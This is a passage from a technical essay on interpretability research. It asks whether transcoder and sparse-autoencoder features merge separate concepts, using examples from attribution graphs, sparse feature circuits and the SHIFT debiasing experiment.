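The numbers don't fit that conclusion very well. If the two groups acted independently, removing both should lower accuracy by about 19 percentage points, the same as removing the 63 alone. It actually lowers accuracy by nearly 64. If all three figures are for features removed at the same strength, the poorly matched features matter a lot once the others are gone. They might carry a second copy of the same information. Or accuracy may be a misleading measure, because a model can lose much of its margin between the right answer and the next best one before it starts making mistakes.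 Either way, testing the 24 features by themselves was not enough to dismiss them.

This case supports the periodic account for Llama and shows that a transcoder can recover most of the relevant neurons. It doesn't settle the question for Haiku, because the two models may add differently and the "6 and 9" feature comes from a cross-layer transcoder, while the Llama dictionaries are per-layer transcoders.

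### Three neurons for "red"

A feature without a matching neuron can still describe something real. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three neurons were active on the Russian word, and none of them stood for "red" alone:

| Neuron | Responds to |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", and words such as "transparent" |
| 7405 | colour words in general |
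| 10102 | "red", and similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy" |

One of their own transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder of one such feature was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, mainly 0.68 times neuron 5039 plus 0.38 times neuron 7405. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The weights make sense because the colour neuron helps separate "red" from "transparent".

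The graph from Google's transcoder for the same layer had no such feature. It had only features that matched the three neurons, including one with the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". So a researcher would get a "red" node from one dictionary and a "red or transparent" node from the other.

The second diagram would do better on a count of neuron matches, but the first may be more useful. Later layers receive the sum of the neurons' outputs, and ablations suggest that neurons 5039 and 7405 together push the model towards "red". As with the three threshold neurons, the sum can be more specific than any single neuron's output. The evidence is thin, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call it preliminary. Their transcoder was also older and read from a different point in the model, which could account for some of the difference.

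The example also shows that "a unit for two concepts" can mean two things. Neuron 5039 responds to either "red" or "transparent", while the "6 and 9" feature responds only when both of its concepts are present. Only the second kind of unit combines its concepts, so a circuit diagram should show it as a step.

### How far to trust neurons as the standard

Using neurons to check features makes sense only if the neurons are reasonably easy to interpret. For years most researchers assumed they weren't, which is why they built dictionaries. Several groups challenged this assumption in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features.

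The argument most directly relevant to merged features is based on both what activates a neuron and what the neuron writes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes computing with religion, but it adds "John" in both cases.

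In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of the resulting units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He argues that when a neuron seems to mix concepts, they usually grew out of one another, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

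That last choice is the difficulty with the "6 and 9" feature, because "detects a 6 and a 9" could count as one job or as two concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by his colleagues at Goodfire, avoids some of this problem by classifying neurons by their role in the computation. It traces which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. A real "6 and 9" neuron would be easy to recognise this way, because it would get input from the last digits of both numbers and its output would promote a sum ending in 5.

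A computation can depend on many neurons even if each one has a clear role. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. The largest model has 21,504 neurons per layer, so it would need roughly 4,600 in each layer at every token. The transcoders Google published for that model use about 40 features per layer, so at least some of those features must represent the combined effect of many neurons.

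Facts seem to be spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), describes each neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each neuron contributes to any direction.

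The same calculation would test the "6 and 9" feature much better than suppressing it. Researchers would run the 10,000 addition problems through Haiku, find the neurons that contribute most to the directions the feature writes, and draw an operand plot for each one. If the plots for one or a few neurons show the feature's grid of separate points, Haiku itself computes the conjunction. If the plots show broad bands or overlapping patches, and only the neurons' total picks out the right answers, the transcoder has replaced a shared computation with a lookup table. Haiku's weights aren't public, so only Anthropic can run this test.

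## Copenhagen and Denmark: steps lost in an 18-layer model's graphs

Facts about people and places have no counterpart to the operand plot, so researchers must rely much more on the graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model, the steps in the graph depend on the type of transcoder. The prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the expected answer is "Denmark".

The PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph replaces the repeated Copenhagen features with a few in layer 1. In outline:

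```
Per-layer transcoders

  Copenhagen --> Copenhagen --> ... --> Denmark

|
      output <-- ... <-- Denmark <-- Copenhagen

Cross-layer transcoder

  Copenhagen (layer 1) --> Denmark (layer 8) --> output
```

Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for the CLT graph and 3.7 for the PLT graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node to add up to 1, and weight each path from the prompt to the output by the product of its edges. A graph with a seven-step path can therefore have a low average. If that path carried 30% of the influence and two-step paths carried the rest, the average would be 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5. Copying steps and real computations count equally toward the average, so it can't show which kind the CLT removed.

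### Reasons for preferring the shorter graph

Copying is common in transformers. In many of them, including the 18-layer model, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the model divides the stream by its size before reading it, so old information fades unless later layers write it again. Many of the near-duplicates in PLT graphs come from this rewriting.

The shorter graph is easier to read, and researchers don't have to find and group the duplicates themselves. It also has fewer places where a path can break. If one of the PLTs lacks a Copenhagen feature, the path ends at an error node.

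Another pair of graphs, for a sentence about telephone interviews with patent examiners, suggests how much such breaks matter. The completeness score, the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes, was 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs. The replacement scores differed much more, at 0.61 and 0.37. Path length could explain most of this gap. If each step avoids an error node with a probability equal to the completeness score, and the paths are as long as in the Copenhagen graphs, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. On this rough estimate, leaving out steps raises a CLT's replacement score, whether or not the model takes those steps.

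The CLT has a different causal structure from the model, and its graph can't show Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does this, the CLT is unfaithful in this case. The sparsity penalty increases little when the CLT uses extra decoder vectors, so training does little to keep the steps separate.

### Copying and feedback

A small made-up model shows what the CLT could lose. Its four layers add these amounts to the residual stream:

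| Layer | Adds | Copenhagen so far | Denmark so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copenhagen: 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Denmark: 1 × Copenhagen | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Copenhagen: ½ × Denmark | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Denmark: 1 × Copenhagen | 1.5 | 2.5 |

One CLT feature in layer 1 could write all four amounts directly. Halving its activation would halve every later number, and halving Copenhagen in layer 1 of the real model would do the same. Experiments on the first feature therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

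Erasing Denmark from the stream after layer 2 does give different results in the model and the CLT. In the model, layer 3 then adds nothing and layer 4 adds 1, so Denmark ends at 1. The CLT feature still writes its fixed 1.5 in layer 4, so the CLT predicts 1.5.

Every step in this model is a weighted sum, so Copenhagen and Denmark don't interact. The CLT loses the order of the steps and the feedback from Denmark to Copenhagen. If layer 3 responded only when both concepts were strong, the CLT could hide that interaction too.

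Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the 18-layer model has this feedback. It might be an artifact of the PLTs. Texts that mention Copenhagen often mention Denmark, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in toy models that such correlations can tilt a feature's decoder. A Denmark feature with a decoder tilted towards Copenhagen would have an edge to a later Copenhagen feature even if the model had no such step.

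General measurements of faithfulness don't clearly favour PLTs either. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the model, the two kinds of transcoder matched the direction of its response about equally well. The PLTs had a smaller error one layer later, but the largest PLTs then accumulated error slightly faster.

In a joint report from several laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues say it is still an open question what a CLT's cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. One hypothesis is that MLPs partly just pass information on linearly, and that the connections capture this. If so, PLTs with an added linear connection from input to output should do about as well as CLTs, but in their tests these PLTs generally didn't.

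### Supernodes

Researchers merge more concepts by hand after training. A pruned attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar nodes into supernodes. For example, they asked the model to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes.

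Depending on what they want to explain, the researchers may group features by the texts that activate them, by their effects on the output, or by their edges. They generally want the features in a box to promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. None of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

The number on the arrow between two boxes is a weighted average over the target box's members. Each member's value is the sum of its normalised edges from all members of the source box, and members that get more of their input from outside the target box get more weight. This average doesn't show which source features contributed, or whether the target needed several of them together.

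A supernode is easier to undo than a merged feature because the full graph still contains the supernode's members and their separate edges, but the simplified diagram doesn't show them.

Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features from written descriptions instead. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model found a supernode for the intermediate place (here, Texas). On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

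Their method does not use each feature's layer or the edges between features. On the PLT graph for Copenhagen, it would probably put all the Copenhagen features in one box and all the Denmark features in another. This would hide the reinforcing chain, even though the PLTs had kept its steps separate.

Another problem with grouping features by what activates them is that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output, according to *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic clustering method. If such features share a box, their effects could cancel out and leave the box with a weak arrow, and a reader might conclude that none of the features matters.

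### Michael Jordan and other celebrities

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the graph. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from the name to features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

The second path starts at a box labelled "Michael Jordan and celebrities". The interactive graph lists the inputs to one of the basketball features, and eleven of them are members of this box:

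| Members of the box | Features | Total edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 2 | 0.071 |
| Michael Jordan and other famous Michaels | 1 | 0.055 |
| "Jordan" as a word or surname | 3 | 0.104 |
| Famous Michaels | 1 | 0.011 |
| Jordan and something unrelated | 4 | 0.062 |
| Total | 11 | 0.303 |

The unrelated concepts include rhythm, air conditioners and the Old West. Another feature in the box is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers include such features if the features share something relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for a diagram of one prompt, but the box's label is a poor guide to what the same features do on other prompts.

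Less than a quarter of the listed weight comes from the two features for "Michael Jordan" alone. The arrow from the box could mean that the model identifies the person and retrieves his sport, that the surname alone suggests basketball, or that "Michael" and "Jordan" each add some evidence and a later unit combines them. More than one of these could be true, and the arrow doesn't show how much each contributes.

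The largest single input to this basketball feature, at 0.201, comes from another basketball feature in layer 7. Both belong to the same supernode, so the simplified diagram also omits this step.

A researcher could measure the interaction by running the prompt with four names: "Michael Jordan", "Michael" with an obscure surname, an obscure first name with "Jordan", and two obscure names. Applying the interaction formula to the four scores for "basketball" would show how much the full name contributes beyond its two words, but not where in the model they combine.

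The name and the sport words may not need to interact at all. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines the same prompt in another model and splits the output of individual attention heads into a part from the subject and a part from the relation, "plays the sport of". For one head, the results were:

| Word | Subject | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | not in the top five | 1.082 | 1.354 |
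| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The relation alone ranked "games" first, and adding the subject moved "basketball" to the top. A model can therefore select "basketball" without a unit that detects the person and the question together. The addition itself is expected, because a head's output is always a sum over tokens once the attention pattern is fixed.

In the 18-layer model, suppressing either the name box or the sport box greatly reduced the score for "basketball" and had less effect on the other box. This is evidence that the two boxes affect the score through parallel paths. Testing whether their effects add would also require suppressing both boxes together.

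### Twelve prompts that continue with "during"

Ameisen and colleagues often label features by the word they promote, such as "say 'during'". To see how general these features are, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. One feature in the smallest CLT, which has 300,000 features, was active on six prompts. In the largest, which has 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

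A likely reason is that each feature combines the word with a kind of context. Such combinations reduce the number of active features, as with "blue square", and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. But the test covers only one word and can't rule out that Haiku itself has separate units for different uses of "during".

Researchers who want a node for the word therefore have to group the context-specific features into a supernode. But a graph contains only the features that are active on its prompt, so two graphs can each have a "say 'during'" box with no members in common. The shared label can lead readers to assume that the mechanism is also shared, though the graphs provide no evidence of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study how mechanisms generalise across prompts.

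They also concede that their features are often at a different level of abstraction from the one they care about. A smaller CLT would have more general features but would capture less of the computation. They think the solution is probably a hierarchical dictionary with both general and specific features.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues hope that varied training data and the requirement to match every layer make their CLTs more faithful, but they concede they can't guarantee it, so they check the graphs against the model.

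One test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking how strongly features affect later ones.

A rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted amounts are right. If a graph predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the real effects are 1, 10 and 100, the correlation is still perfect. The researchers also used absolute values, so the correlation doesn't measure whether the graph is right about one feature promoting or suppressing another. Direct edges are almost certain to pass the test, so the correlation for longer chains is probably lower than 0.72.

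The researchers compared how the whole local replacement model and the original responded to a disturbance. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if the replacement model's response has the best possible size. Most of the error at this point therefore seems to come from the direction of the response rather than its size.

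In later layers, the predicted direction gets gradually less accurate and the predicted size can be extremely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation causes this, because the original model keeps rescaling its residual stream and the replacement can't. A prediction about the next layer is much more trustworthy than one about an effect many layers later.

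### Perturbing a whole supernode

In their case studies, the researchers usually test supernodes instead of single features, as they did for addition, and they call this validation very coarse. The size of the effect depends partly on how they grouped features into supernodes. In the acronym graph, the supernode for "say an A in second place" had one feature, while the one for "say D first" had six. Suppressing the "say an A in second place" supernode had little effect until they multiplied its activation by −5 instead of the usual −1.

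Multiplying all members by the same factor also can't show how they combine. Suppose a box contains features a and b, both with an activation of 1. The table compares three ways in which a later unit could use them:

| Change to the box | 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) | 2 ReLU(2a − 1) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both × 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both × −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
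| Only b × 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The first unit needs both features, the second depends only on a, and the third adds them. Trying several factors distinguishes the third unit from the other two, because its output falls in a straight line. But the first two give the same output for every factor, since a and b always change together, so a threshold in the results could come from a real interaction or from the response to a single feature. Only the last row, which changes b alone, distinguishes all three.

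Patel and colleagues' experiments have this limitation too. Suppressing the supernode for the intermediate place lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the supernode raised it. This is good evidence that the supernode matters, but it doesn't show which of its members are necessary or whether they are needed together.

Reproducing an intervention result can establish little about the features behind it, as a replication of another result from the circuit-tracing work shows. In the original study, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. The researchers found features for the planned words at the preceding line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the shape of the original intervention curve in open models, but none of its probes recovered the planned-word features at the line break.

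## Verb agreement and gender bias: merged concepts in sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) drew circuits of SAE features for subject-verb agreement and for a classifier that guesses people's professions, averaging over many prompts of the same kind. They did not test whether a feature merges two concepts, but they labelled the nodes by hand, and several labels name two concepts.

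### From gradients to a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used Google's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They rewrote each of these vectors as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Every feature activation and every error vector is then a possible node in the circuit.

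To measure a node's effect, they use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). The metric m is the log probability of the verb that fits the patch input minus that of the verb that fits the clean input, here "are" and "is". The effect of a node a is the change in m when the model reads the clean input but a takes its value from the patch input:

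effect = m(clean input, with a = a_patch) − m(clean input)

Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every node. A gradient gives estimates for all nodes at once:

estimate = (slope of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

The slope at a single point can be misleading. If m = ReLU(a − ½) and a rises from 0 to 1, m rises by ½, but its slope at 0 is zero. The researchers therefore use integrated gradients, which average the slope over ten points between the two values. In this example the slope is 1 at five of the points and 0 at the rest, which gives the correct estimate of ½. In Pythia the single-point estimate was usually good, but it was too small for the first MLP and the early residual stream.

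They average each node's effect over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in either direction. The edge from a node u to a later node d has its own estimate and threshold:

edge = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u_patch − u_clean)

The second slope ignores any influence of u that passes through nodes in between. If u rises from 0 to 2 and the slopes are 3 and 0.5, the edge is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

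The edges in a sparse feature circuit estimate changes in the final metric, whereas those in an attribution graph are exact contributions to a feature's pre-activation. The gradients used for these estimates pass through the original model's attention patterns, so an edge can include the effect of attending to a different word. But a node's incoming edges don't add up to its activation, and an average over many prompts may not describe any single prompt well.

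Measuring one node at a time also works against separate features that interact. Take the AND gate y = 2 ReLU(a + b − 1), with y as the output, and compare features for a and b with a merged feature for both:

| Clean input → patch input | Change in y | Effect of a | Effect of b | Effect of merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither → both | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| both → neither | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

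In the first row, changing a alone has no effect because b is still absent. The metric always favours the patch input's answer, so the effects in the second row count as positive. With the same number of pairs in each direction, the averages are 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for the merged feature. A threshold of 1.5 would remove the two separate features from the diagram and keep the merged one.

Interactions between features may matter less for verb agreement than for some other tasks. In three larger models, Ma and colleagues found that the separate effects of SAE features explained more of the models' behaviour on agreement than on factual recall.

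### Faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues score a circuit C by how much of the model's performance it preserves:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average metric for the full model, m(C) is the average when every node outside the circuit takes its average value at its token position, and m(∅) is the average when every node does. The ideal score is 1. Completeness is the same formula applied to everything except the circuit, and its ideal score is 0, since nothing outside a complete circuit should help with the task. The researchers leave the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early nodes respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different ones.

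A merged feature can get perfect scores on both faithfulness and completeness. Suppose half the inputs contain a and b and the other half contain neither, so that the merged feature's average activation is ½. On an input with both concepts, the full model outputs 2. With the merged feature set to its average, the output is 1. A circuit containing only this feature restores the output to 2, so its faithfulness is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, and its completeness is (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0. As with ablation, the results would be the same if the model added a and b, so high faithfulness is compatible with any interaction inside the feature.

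### The agreement circuits

The agreement data cover four constructions. In those that look hardest, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. For example, the verb that follows "The athlete that the managers like" must agree with "athlete". The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

Across these constructions, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma explained most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, it took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. The comparison favors the features, because each error node contains a whole vector and can have as much effect as many neurons. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely reduced the circuits' faithfulness. The "neurons" also included single coordinates of the residual stream, which no nonlinear function has acted on. On the same benchmark,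 Arora and colleagues later found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour.

For a closer look at sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that gave diagrams small enough to label. The Pythia circuit has 86 nodes and the Gemma circuit 223, and each has a faithfulness of 0.21. About four fifths of the performance that the score measures is therefore missing from the diagrams they interpreted. Of Pythia's 86 nodes, 69 are features and 17 are error vectors. For a sentence such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the circuit looks roughly like this:

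```
  "girls"                "that"                "hate"
  number of subject ---> start of clause ---> verb form ---> have / has
  (48 features)          (5 features)         (16 features)
         |                                        ^
         +----------------------------------------+
```

Features on the subject detect its number and promote matching verbs. Other features detect the boundaries of the clause and help move information about the subject's number to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma also has features that track number through a whole noun phrase. One of them is active throughout phrases with a plural head noun, except on singular phrases inside them. In both models, the circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for relative clauses, so most of these features are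 not specific to one construction.

### Number and position in one node

Marks and colleagues showed the labels of the full Pythia circuit in a conference talk. These are some of the nodes that combine two concepts ("NP" stands for noun phrase):

| Word | Label | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| subject | "plural professions" | number, type of noun |
| subject | "animate plural nouns" | number, animacy |
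| "that" | "tokens after plural nouns" | number, position |
| last word of clause | "End of plural NPs, promotes plural verbs" | number, position |

The nodes on the subject may be harmless. English verbs agree with "doctors" and "tables" in the same way, so later layers could use only the plural part of "plural professions". The diagram doesn't show whether they do.

"End of plural NPs" leaves more unexplained, because the model has to combine the subject's number with the fact that the clause is over. An attention head might copy the number only to the end of the clause, in which case the model creates the combination itself and the node is correct. Or the number might be available at every word after the subject, with a separate signal for the end of the clause, and the SAE might have merged the two into one feature because that is sparser.

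The agreement data can't distinguish these accounts. Both sentences in a pair end at the same point, so a feature for "end of noun phrase" alone would have the same activation in both. The difference a_patch − a_clean would be zero, and so would the feature's effect, however much the model relied on it. The faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the omission either, because setting a feature to its average changes nothing if its activation is the same in every sentence. With these data, position can enter the diagram only through features that also respond to number.

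This also casts doubt on some labels that name only one concept. At the word "that", the circuit has nodes labelled "relative pronouns" and "prepositions and relative pronouns". Both sentences in a pair have "that" in the same place, so a pure relative-pronoun feature would have no effect. These nodes passed the threshold, so their activations must depend on the subject's number. They may be merged features, or their encoders may pick up a little of the plural direction, like the tilted features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models. In either case, the labels omit the dependence on number that put the nodes in the circuit.

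A better test would vary number and position separately:

| | Inside the clause | End of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The girl that the | The girl that the assistants hate |
| Plural | The girls that the | The girls that the assistants hate |

A researcher would subtract the singular vector from the plural one at the last word of each prompt, using the attention output that the SAE takes as input. If the difference contains a plural direction only at the end of the clause, the model has combined number with position. If the direction is equally strong in both columns but the feature is active only at the end, the SAE has combined them.

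Another of the paper's circuits also has a node that combines two concepts, but each concept has its own nodes in earlier layers, so the reader can see where they combine. When Pythia continues a numbered list, one group of features detects a repeated pattern containing a particular number, and another promotes the next item in any sequence. Both groups feed a layer-5 feature that turns "3" into "4" in lists whose items begin with the same text.

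### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could use either gender or profession to get the right answer. The test set contains equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

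The classifier is a linear function of the model's residual stream averaged over all the words in a biography. Because these data contain no pairs, the researchers computed the classifier's circuit by measuring the effect of setting each feature to zero. They then read the texts that activate each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession. They rejected 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. They set the rejected features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the linear function on the same biased data.

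The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations.

| Model and classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia, ablated and retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
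| Pythia, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma, features ablated | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, ablated and retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Gemma, trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect. After retraining, both classifiers were nearly as good as ones trained on balanced data. Retraining is a strict test because gender still predicted every label in the training set. If much usable information about gender had survived the ablation, the classifier could have learned to rely on it again.

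### What a "female nurse" feature would do

SHIFT requires the researcher to keep or remove each feature as a whole. Keeping a "female nurse" feature leaves gender information in the classifier, while removing it also discards information about profession. Suppose the classifier adds 2 to its score for a woman and 1 for a nurse, and answers "nurse" when the total exceeds a threshold. One dictionary has separate "female" and "nurse" features. Another has a merged feature for female nurses, and uses its "nurse" feature only for male nurses and its "female" feature only for female professors. The researcher ablates the "female" feature in both dictionaries.

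| Biography | Original score | Separate features | Merged feature kept | Merged feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female professor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We assume that retraining puts the threshold halfway between the scores of the female nurses and male professors in the training set. With separate features, the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier gets every answer right. If the researcher keeps the merged feature, the threshold is 1.5 and the classifier gets male nurses wrong. If the researcher removes it, the two training groups have the same score, so retraining can't separate them.

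The experiment with neurons shows this problem in practice. Most neurons in the circuit were too hard to interpret to select by hand, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the ones that contributed most to gender. In Pythia, setting 55 of these neurons to their average values raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%, and the classifier still matched gender 73.2% of the time. In Gemma, ablating 43 neurons lowered the worst group's accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. The researchers' explanation is that the neurons most involved in gender also help to identify the profession.

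The SAE features clearly did better. Retraining on the biased data brought Gemma's accuracy to 95.0%, so most of the information about profession must have survived the ablation. Its lower accuracy before retraining was more likely caused by a shifted threshold than by lost information. The accuracies in the table imply that one of the two groups whose gender and profession conflict was at 50% and the other at about 99%. If most of the information about gender had been in features like "female nurse", the results after retraining could hardly have been this good.

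### How much the result shows about merged features

Gender and profession are unusually easy to separate here, so this case doesn't show that merged features are rare. A biography indicates gender mainly through words like "she" and profession through words like "nurse", and a feature's activation belongs to a single token. Because the classifier averages over the whole text, both concepts can contribute without being present at the same token.

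*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that the result depends largely on features for single words. Ten of the 55 features ablated in Pythia belong to the SAE for the embeddings, which represent each word before the model reads any context. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the result for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. An embedding feature for "she" can't include the person's profession, because the model has not yet connected the two words.

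The post also describes a simpler method, deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and training on what remains. This gave 93.7% and 89.2% with a classifier on Pythia's layer 1, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, however, profession accuracy was only 86.5%. SHIFT has the advantage of not requiring the researcher to know in advance which unwanted signal to look for. But if SHIFT works here because it effectively deletes words, the result is poor evidence about concepts that a model combines in later layers.

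Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model. *SAEBench* (2025) adds a dataset of Amazon reviews and presents the test as a way to measure whether an SAE has separate features for distinct concepts. Both use the score

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

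By this formula, the scores without retraining are (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. Readers could easily mistake Gemma's low score for a sign of merged features, but retraining recovered nearly all the accuracy. A high score is also ambiguous if features for single words are enough to produce it.

### Dependence on the dictionary and the labels

The outcome of SHIFT also depends on the SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with one specialised for the subject matter, which raised worst-group accuracy before retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%. The specialised SAE might separate gender from profession better, but it also had features for information that the general SAE had left in its error nodes. Those features could explain the gain even if both SAEs merged the two concepts to the same extent. After retraining, the accuracies were almost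 equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

Marks and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations. Their method needs a set of SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train, and whatever the SAEs miss remains uninterpreted. In an earlier draft, they observed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. That is a reason to prefer those SAEs, but a merged feature can also reduce the error. For Gemma they used SAEs with an L0 close to 100, about half the value that worked best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on the same model, so the low L0 probably caused some mixing.

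They also acknowledge that much of their evaluation is qualitative, and that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks. They asked people to rate the interpretability of Pythia's units from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random features 52.8 and features from the agreement circuit 62.3. But the annotators often described a feature by its subject matter, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical properties such as plural nouns. A feature that combines a topic with a grammatical number could therefore get a high rating and a label that mentions only the topic.

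## Testing whether features act independently, and what the tests miss

Readers of a circuit diagram usually assume they can add up the effects of its features. Ma and colleagues test this assumption by removing many combinations of features on the same prompt and checking how well the features' separate effects predict the model's output. They call their measure the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR).

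For each prompt, they take the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position. Each feature contributes its activation times its decoder column to the residual stream vector x. For a subset S of the 16 features, they keep the contributions in S and subtract the others:

x(S) = x − (sum of the contributions of the features not in S)

The rest of x stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the original vector exactly. They then run the remaining layers and record a score y(S), such as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one.

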